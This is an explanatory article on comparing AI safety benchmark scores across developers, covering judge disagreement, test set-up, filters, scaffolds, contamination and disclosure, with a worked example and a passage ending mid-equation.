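# Comparing AI Safety Benchmark Scores Across Laboratories, and the Problem of Benchmark Contamination

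## What a safety score is and when two scores can be compared

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, meant to measure how often a language model behaves unsafely. Some benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model ought to decline. Others test for social bias or over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Each model usually gets a single score, either the violation rate (the share of responses that break the benchmark's safety standard) or the share of responses that are safe. Developers, the companies and groups that train the models, publish these scores when they release a model. Government institutes, universities and independent bodies also publish scores. Scores listed in the same table are often not directly comparable, because they were produced in different ways.

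### From one request to a percentage

A request for help writing a text message that tricks a pensioner into giving up her bank details would fit the fraud category of SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt harmful prompts. The tester, meaning whoever runs the test, sends the prompt to the model under a particular set-up: any instructions placed before the request, the sampling settings that control randomness, the available tools, the access route and the length limit. A judge, which may be another model, a classifier or a person, decides whether the model's response is safe. The tester repeats this for the other 99 prompts and averages the verdicts. The testing platform behind aiXamine's *LLaMA Guard 4* works this way, and its final score is the fraction of responses that the judge marks safe.

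Every link in this chain can change the score. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue entry for that benchmark, reports that Stanford's public leaderboard HELM Safety ran the 100 prompts with no system prompt (standing instructions before the request), whereas the original tests ran each model under two system-prompt conditions. The leaderboard also keeps graded ratings between 0 and 1, while in the version described in aiXamine's *Simple Safety Tests*, the model GPT-4o labels each response either safe or unsafe. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are plainly safe, 4 are plainly unsafe and 6 are borderline. Half marks for the borderline responses give a score of 93%. A two-way judge gives 90% if it counts them all as unsafe and 96% if it counts them all as safe.

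Wording that has no bearing on safety can also sway automatic judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which source of content was safer, and found that apologetic phrasing alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. OpenAI (2025) ran into a related problem when it tested jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a forbidden request) on its own models and two from its rival Anthropic. The automatic judge rated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from the judge's mistakes, which tended to occur when a model declined with some nuance or redirected the request. The Claude models did this more often.

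A score also depends on how the results are averaged. That jailbreak test had 60 questions with roughly 20 variations of each, and OpenAI's main figure covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. A plain average over all the attempts would be the same or higher.

Scores also depend on the choice of prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected scores from two Stanford leaderboards on the same day in November 2025. The first two columns below come from its *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and the last from its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, is one of the five benchmarks in the HELM Safety average. In every column, a higher score is safer.

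| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench alone | HELM AIR average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Grok-4 trails GPT-5 by 0.14 on one average and by 0.53 on the other. No model in the table scored below 0.92 on the four HELM Safety benchmarks other than HarmBench, so HarmBench accounts for nearly all of the spread in the HELM Safety averages. Without HarmBench, Grok-4 would average about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.98.

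So Grok-4's score of 0.84 depends on the prompts, the set-up, the judge and the averaging rule as well as on the model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) likewise ties its testing tool's raw scores to a named set of scenarios and a named configuration. Two scores are comparable if the prompts, set-up, judge and averaging rule were the same for both, or if someone has measured how much any differences in these affect the scores. Even then, a gap between the scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same test.

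### Four terms and one example

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for the ways a number can be reliable or unreliable. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called for a "model metrology", arguing that the people who study language models also build the instruments for measuring them.

Suppose a benchmark of 200 harmful prompts is posted online. Tester A runs it three times on a model and gets violation rates of 6%, 7% and 6.5%. Tester B runs it three times on the same model and gets 11%, 12% and 11.5%. Repeatability is how closely results match when one tester repeats the same test with the same set-up. It is good here, because each tester's results stay within one percentage point. Reproducibility is how closely results match when different testers run the same test on the same model. It is poor here, because the two testers' averages differ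 by five points. If tester B then measures a rival model at 9%, the rival looks worse than the first model when compared with A's results, but better when compared with B's.

Suppose the testers trace their disagreement to the judge, adopt a common one, and both get 6.5%. The score is now reproducible, but it may not be valid, meaning it may not measure the safety property it is said to measure. If 200 new requests, phrased as real users would phrase them, produce violations 18% of the time, then 6.5% is a bad guide to how the model responds to real users.

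Contamination means that test prompts, answers or close copies of them have influenced the training or selection of the model. Suppose the developer's next version has learned from the 200 public prompts. Both testers would now report 1%, while the rate on fresh requests would still be 18%. Saxon and colleagues compare this to an exam in which a studious scholar and an answer key both get full marks, although only the scholar knows the subject. Test material can reach a model through web pages in the training data, among other routes.

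A score can also lack validity without contamination. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools instead of only answering. For AgentHarm, the audit defines the safety score as 1 minus the average share of each harmful task's grading criteria that the agent meets. An agent that tries to do harm but fails therefore earns credit for safety. The other three benchmarks measure different things, although someone could label all four scores "safety". R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in stored records, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent resists malicious instructions planted in the material it reads.

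### Who tests whom

People speak of "comparing safety scores" for three quite different exercises.

In the most common kind of comparison, two developers each test their own model and a reader lines up the results. The prompts, set-up, judge and averaging may all differ. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed the release documents of 31 leading models as of March 2024. Developers reported safety results for 24 of them. For 13 of those 24, they had used undisclosed proprietary test data, and for three they had used nothing else. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the only open dataset used for more than five models. Much of the testing remains in-house. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described in November 2026 how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each run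 their own framework. Such scores can show whether a developer's new model does better than its last one, if the test stayed the same. They are weak evidence about which of two developers has the safer model, especially as the published documents often omit how the developer reached the result.

In the second exercise, several testers evaluate the same model. Any disagreement must then come from the testers' methods or from chance, so this is the way to measure reproducibility, provided they all run the same test. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, but NIST, the US standards agency, described their tests as "separate but complementary". Using separate tests covered a wider range of risks but could not show whether the two institutes would have got the same score.

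Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models and on its own. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Because one tester applies the same test to both companies' models, a large gap in scores is evidence of a real difference between the models. An outside tester also brings scenarios that the model's developer had not thought of.

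The scores still support only rough comparisons, and neither company claimed a precise one. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had discovered while working on particular models, so the Claude models faced attacks developed against other models. OpenAI left Claude's extended thinking (step-by-step reasoning) on in most of its tests, while Anthropic turned it off in its broad automated audit. Claude Opus 4 was the judge in that audit, and the scores depended so heavily on "a fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts" that Bowman and colleagues called the absolute values not meaningful. Because each company used its own tests, the results don't show whether the two would have given the same model the same score.

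OpenAI and Anthropic may try cross-testing again. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations over a legally binding pact under which each company would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, described the two companies as close to signing a deal.

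### The model and the product

In all three exercises, one score can also come from a bare model and the other from a product. A bare model is what a tester reaches through a developer's programming interface, ideally with external filters off. A product such as ChatGPT can add its own instructions and safety filters. Bowman and colleagues studied models and warned that many of their findings would not apply to ChatGPT. Both companies had also relaxed some of the interface's external filters because they would have interfered with the tests.

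The difference between a model's score and a product's score can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer's model gives harmful answers to 8 of 100 harmful requests and a filter stops 6 of them. The model's violation rate is 8% and the product's is 2%. If this developer reports the 2% and a second developer reports 5% for a model without a filter, the first developer looks safer, although its model has the higher violation rate.

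Which figure matters depends on who needs it. A school buying a chatbot wants the product's rate. Someone worried about the developer's staff using a model internally may need the bare model's rate, because the public product's filters may not be in place there. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, interviewed in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

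Testing whole products has its own drawback. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variance.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model or fix it first, and frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework make automated tests a formal part of that process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests. For regulators, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts benchmark results by the risk categories of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*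 presented the 2025 cross-test results to businesses as help in choosing a model.

It is less clear how much influence the published benchmarks have. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks. They want developers to use the benchmarks to measure progress and make comparisons across the industry. One did not know whether anyone had adopted theirs. Another saw no clear consequence of a bad score and thought that companies often publicise such benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

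The more people trust scores that are not comparable, the more harm those scores do. A buyer may pay for a model that seems safer only because a lenient judge scored it. A regulator who sets one pass mark for scores from different chains will be stricter with some developers than with others, more or less at random. A release committee may mistake a change of judge for an improvement in the model. Developers also have a reason to prefer easy tests, because a hard test makes their model look worse than a competitor's without any benefit that customers can see.

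### HELM Safety and what followed

HELM Safety, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in November 2024, is the best-known attempt to put many models through one chain. Its first version ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench (321 prompts) and AnthropicRedTeam (38,961 attacks) contain harmful requests. XSTest has 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe, to test for both over-refusal and compliance with unsafe requests.

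In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues first checked which results were already public for 24 models on five benchmarks. Only 17 of the 120 pairings of model and benchmark had a full evaluation of the current model. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o, had no result on any of the five benchmarks.

They also cited a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The 102 were open datasets, 80 of them made specifically for evaluation, and Röttger and colleagues looked for them in release documents. Seven of the 12 appeared only once, so developers had few benchmarks in common. The count excludes developers' private tests, so it doesn't measure how much testing took place.

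Coverage has since improved considerably. Version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard has results for 81 models on SimpleSafetyTests and, according to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, for 81 on XSTest. But the Stanford AIMS catalogue marks both benchmarks as saturated, meaning that most models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. The software behind the leaderboard went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so Stanford is no longer developing it at full pace.

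The number of benchmarks has kept growing. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 of them and argues that different benchmarks use the same metric name for different calculations, though it has not counted how often. For agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found 2 core benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Of those 40, 26 give the agent only a narrow set of tools, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that lacked the means to do harm. Only one of the 40 explicitly measures over-refusal. Efforts to improve reporting include *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for published results but warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous test.

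## Checking whether two published scores were measured alike

Checking whether two developers ran the same test requires the two release documents (usually called model cards or system cards), any code or methods notes published with them, and a list of things to look for. It doesn't require access to the models. If a developer doesn't state an item, that item is unknown and doesn't count as a match.

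### The checklist

1. Model version. Developers often sell several versions under one family name, so look for a dated or numbered version. Even the right name is not proof. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had to discard 2,000 responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

2. Prompt subset. Compare the number of prompts with the full size of the benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, for its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests. If a developer gives no number, the percentage can still be a clue. With 100 prompts, one attempt each and a yes-or-no judge, every rate is a whole number, so 2.4% means the tester did something else.

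3. Instructions. These include the system prompt, the wording around each test prompt and the form of the answer. A mismatch is easiest to spot in the answer form, when one developer asks for a letter from a list and the other for free text. Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions, and found four different wordings.

4. Sampling settings. The main ones are temperature, which controls randomness, and the maximum length of a response. The four packages have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If a developer names its package but no temperature, the default is a reasonable guess. Too low a length limit produces answers that stop in mid-sentence.

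5. Number of attempts. Averaging over 5 runs or 25 runs estimates the same rate, only with different precision. Other rules measure something different. Take a model that gives an unsafe response on 2% of attempts, independently each time. If the tester counts a prompt as failed when any of ten attempts is unsafe, the published rate will be about 18%. Phrases such as "best of", "majority vote" or "at least one" are the sign to look for.

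6. Tools and agent software. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and feeds the results back to it. Compare the scaffold's name, the list of tools and any limit on steps or time.

7. Reasoning setting. Many models can reason at length before they answer, and the tester chooses how much. Identical scores at every level are suspicious. Epoch AI saw this with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on Amazon's hosting service, because the chosen level never reached the model.

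8. External filters. Answers that a filter has blocked tend to share one stock wording or arrive as error codes, whereas a model's own refusals usually vary with the request. If only one developer left its filters on, one figure describes a product and the other a model.

9. Access route. The tester may have used the developer's own interface, another company's servers, a reseller or its own hardware. Many blank or cut-off answers point to trouble here, as does a score far below the developer's own figure for the same model.

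10. Judge. Look for the judge's name, version and instructions, and for any check by people. If the judges differ, the cause of a gap stays open: a keyword rule in place of the model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings in Gringras's study.

11. Errors and missing answers. A tester can retry a failed request, leave it out, or count it as safe or unsafe. Add up the reported verdicts and see whether they match the number of prompts times the number of attempts. In one set-up that Gringras tested, the scoring program could not read 5.7% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The model's safety score was 69.8% with those answers counted as unsafe and 74.0% without them.

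Missing answers are a particular concern on safety benchmarks. In a capability test, which measures how well a model does a task, a blank answer counts as wrong. In a test made of harmful requests, a judge will probably mark a blank answer safe because it contains nothing harmful, so a bad connection that causes blank answers can improve the score.

### How far the set-up moves capability scores

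Much of the evidence on set-up effects comes from capability tests. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different wordings and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A single run of 198 questions with a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and scores varied in the same range when Epoch AI kept the set-up unchanged.

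Developers' published GPQA Diamond scores have also been fairly close to independent measurements. In a separate comparison covering one model from each of eight companies, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the published score and its own. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, mostly by less than 2 points. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison could detect gross inflation but might have missed a small amount. The comparison covers only a simple multiple-choice test.

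Agent tests depend far more on the set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Some developers may reasonably choose a standard scaffold because it makes models easier to compare, and others a polished commercial one because it better shows the most a model can do. But scores obtained with these different scaffolds measure different things.

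For open models, which anyone may host, the access route can matter even more. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosting companies and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a summary of Epoch AI's results. Epoch AI traced such gaps to refused connections, blank or truncated answers, and length limits lower than the host had advertised. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For the scores on its public site, Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone, so this gap is larger than a careful tester would publish. On a safety benchmark, the same blank answers could have made GLM-4.6 look safer.

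### How far it moves safety scores

Gringras ran the most detailed test of whether safety scores shift in the same way. The study used six models from six developers, in the versions available in February 2026, and four sets of questions:

- 800 from BBQ, on social bias
- 817 from TruthfulQA, on common falsehoods
- 500 from XSTest and a similar benchmark called OR-Bench, mainly on over-refusal
- 500 on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed.

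Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, though some details changed later. The study produced 60,112 scored responses.

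Overall, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The ReAct and critic scaffolds each lowered that rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

A good part of that drop came from damage to the questions. Most of them were multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, the copies working on those parts almost never received the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 Maverick recovered nothing. So the lower score under map-reduce is weak evidence that the models had become less willing to behave safely.

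The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, the pooled change was 0.4 points, but map-reduce cut Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. A standard correction therefore can't make map-reduce scores comparable with direct ones, because it would have the wrong sign for some models.

Changing the answer form had effects of similar size. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, some of them capability controls, both as multiple-choice and as open questions. The safe share rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA when the options were gone. On sycophancy it rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the order of the models changed:

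| Model | Resisted sycophancy, multiple-choice | Resisted sycophancy, open question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first in one column and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. The same problem will usually affect any two published scores based on different answer formats.

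The wording of instructions can change a score even when the software stays the same. In another experiment, each model went through a chain of four calls, and only the wording of the review instructions changed. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22 for Mistral Large 2. The minimal version of the chain never moved a score by more than 4 points. Under the aggressive wording, the models often answered that they couldn't tell even when the passage contained the answer, which a developer could read as caution but BBQ counts as an error.

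The study has some weaknesses. Gringras worked alone and built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model from the results shrinks the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, but the effect remains clear. The questions cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for requests about weapons or cyberattacks.

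### What developers disclose

The checklist depends on what developers publish, and comparisons over time also require their methods to stay the same. Anthropic has changed its SWE-bench Verified set-up in nearly every release since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran that model on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 runs, at maximum reasoning effort. Some of the rise in Anthropic's scores over those releases may come from these changes in set-up. OpenAI kept to its subset of 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards, which made its scores more consistent with one another but not comparable with Anthropic's.

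Documentation of safety-related tests is patchier. The best evidence concerns tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM is a checklist of what developers should report about such tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to the release documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company met the standard fully or partly for at least one test. No company met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how it tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

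Disclosure also varied between benchmarks. OpenAI fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. All three companies wrote their documents before STREAM existed. But Reed and colleagues chose these documents because they were among the most detailed available, so most other developers probably disclosed less.

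One of their cases shows how the answer format can hide a change in risk. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Someone relying on OpenAI's figures would have missed that improvement. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released o3, so OpenAI was not ignoring it.

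*Evaluation Cards* reports a much broader but shallower audit of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing for 93.9% and maximum response length for 95.6%. The audit had results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 pairings of model and benchmark. Among these, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

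Those figures describe a database assembled from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions. A setting that a developer mentions only in a long release document may be missing from it. The audit also found that where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of those gaps will be due to chance on small benchmarks. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported results, so there was no second score to compare.

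*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that testers had applied consistently across the leading models.

Governments have started to advise testers on disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), asks testers to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. If a model acts as judge, testers should publish its version and instructions, and say how far people checked its verdicts. ISED accepts that testers must withhold some prompts, such as those that could help an attacker.

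ISED also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better. Epoch AI already follows some of this advice. It states that it uses each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt, and it publishes the code that defines several of its tests.

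### A shared record for results

Much of the work in the checklist consists of hunting for settings in documents with different layouts. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common file format to reduce that work, together with a public database that already covers more than 22,000 models. Each record describes one test run in five blocks:

- the source: who ran the test, and whether that was the developer, an outside party or the person submitting the record
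- the model, and how the tester reached it
- the settings, such as temperature and length limit
- the results, with the type and range of each metric, its uncertainty, and whether a higher number is better
- optionally, the individual prompts, responses and scores.

The last block is the most useful for comparing safety scores because it lets someone else count the blank answers or run a new judge over the old responses.

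Contributors may leave fields blank, since a strict standard would exclude most existing results, and the record shows which fields are missing. The database also keeps conflicting results, with the context that explains them. For example, it holds two scores for the older model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One tester got 63.7 and another got 48.8 because they used different software. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that results for nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 points.

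Batzner and colleagues tried the format by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's testing software, and comparing their scores with Stanford's published ones answer by answer. This revealed causes of disagreement that a comparison of averages would have missed. On one benchmark, the scores agreed for roughly 92% of the answers, about what random sampling would produce. On another, the same selection procedure had picked different examples because a data-processing step had changed the order of the rows. On a third, Stanford's stored answers from the Pythia model were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores.

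The format can't supply details that nobody recorded, and the hosting platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of the database's rows. Without such details, a reader may be able to see from the records that two scores disagree, but not why. The format also still only partly supports multi-agent systems and tests that rely on human preferences.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two invented developers, Larch and Quill, each test their latest model on the same public set of 400 harmful prompts. Larch reports a violation rate of 2% and Quill reports 4%. Their release documents give these details:

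| Item | Larch | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated version | Dated version |
| Prompts | All 400 | All 400 |
| Instructions | System prompt urging caution | No system prompt |
| Temperature | 0 | Not stated |
| Attempts | One per prompt | Five per prompt; one unsafe answer is enough to count |
| Tools | None | None |
| Reasoning | On | On |
| External filters | On | Off |
| Access route | Own interface | Own interface |
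| Judge | Larch's own classifier | Another company's model |
| Missing answers | 24, marked safe | Retried until answered |

The prompts, tools, reasoning setting and type of access match, and both developers identify their model properly. The other six items differ or are unknown. Simple arithmetic gives limits on how much two of these six could matter.

Larch's 2% means 8 unsafe answers out of 400 prompts, but 24 of those prompts never got an answer. If the model had answered them, the rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all 24 answers were safe, to 8% (32 out of 400), if all were unsafe.

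Quill's 4% means that 16 prompts drew at least one unsafe answer in five attempts. Between 16 and 80 of its 2,000 answers were therefore unsafe, which is a rate of 0.8% to 4% per answer.

So Larch's rate per answer is between 2% and 8%, and Quill's is between 0.8% and 4%. Quill's model may well have fewer violations. These ranges don't account for Larch's filter and cautious system prompt, which probably lowered its figure, or for the two judges, which could have shifted the result in either direction.

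The difference could also be due to chance. Even if Larch and Quill had used identical set-ups with one attempt per prompt, 8 violations against 16 would give a difference of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 4.4.

These figures show that Larch's filtered system produced 8 responses that Larch's classifier labeled unsafe, and that for 16 of the prompts, Quill's model produced at least one response that Quill's judge labeled unsafe. They don't show that Larch's model is safer than Quill's, or that the two are equally safe.

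Fixing the comparison would take fairly little work. Quill already has five verdicts for each prompt and could publish the plain average. Larch would have to rerun its 400 prompts without the filter and the system prompt, retry any failures, and use a temperature that Quill confirms. One judge could then grade both sets of answers.

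## Making the graders agree

If Larch and Quill let one judge grade both sets of answers, their figures become easier to compare, but the choice of judge still affects how high both figures are. A mathematics test avoids this problem because each question has one right answer, so a program can check the model's answers against a key and every tester gets the same mark. But no key can list every acceptable response to a harmful request. The model may refuse, give half the instructions along with a warning, or agree and then write nothing useful, so a judge has to read the response and decide whether it is acceptable.

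Judges draw that line in different places. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, compared two candidate judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, by giving them the same 190 conversation turns and instructions. GPT-4o found compliance with a harmful request in 12.1% of the turns, and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. In all 14 turns where they disagreed about compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 did not. Grading more turns would have made each figure more precise but would not have brought the two closer. A judge with a low threshold for harm tends to raise the violation rate of every model it grades.

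### Verdicts that survive a change of judge

Judges agree on some verdicts far more than on others. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on four benchmarks and had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, label every response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges' labels gave almost identical over-refusal rates, with a correlation of 0.990. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate was 8.61% under one judge and 8.71% under the other.

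For harmful compliance, the correlation fell to 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The judges mostly disagreed about responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A refusal is usually easy to recognise from its wording, but whether a helpful response is harmful depends on what counts as harm. Part of the drop may be statistical, because harmful-compliance rates varied much less between models than over-refusal rates did, and a narrow spread tends to lower a correlation.

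One of the two researchers also read 50 disputed responses from XSTest and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These add up to 88, but the total could be at most 50 if the judges gave different labels in every case and only exact matches counted. The researcher may have counted refusals and safe compliance as the same verdict. Either way, the check provides little evidence about which judge is better at spotting harm.

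Canada's National Research Council examined disagreement more closely for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). Six judges assessed 300 English responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response.

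Raw agreement is a poor guide to such results. Two judges who each label 95% of responses safe at random will agree on about 90.5% of them. The study therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
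|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On the safety of advice, the judges agreed no better than chance, although their raw agreement was almost 74%. At least some of the disagreement arose because they defined safety differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice in a regulated field, while other judges accepted it. When nearly every verdict is the same, a few disagreements can greatly lower alpha, which probably explains the 0.40 for refusal.

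The judges weren't always consistent with themselves either. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe although it lacked them too. All the responses came from one model, GPT-4o-mini. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right.

Judges set up specifically for safety testing also disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven of them, some taken from published benchmarks and others general safety classifiers, on the same responses and found a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.23. The disagreements followed a pattern, with some judges mainly checking whether the model complied and others checking for content on a list of hazards. Swapping one kind of judge for the other therefore changes what the benchmark measures.

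### Total evaluation error

The ordinary margin of error on a benchmark score covers only the chance selection of test items, not the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a method called total evaluation error, which estimates how much each part of the process contributes to the uncertainty. The method uses statistics from educational testing, where the graders are people.

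The first step is a model of a single verdict. In a safety test, an item is one prompt together with one response to it, and the equation is:

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (ατ)ᵢₕ + (φτ)ᵥₕ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ + ε + ρ

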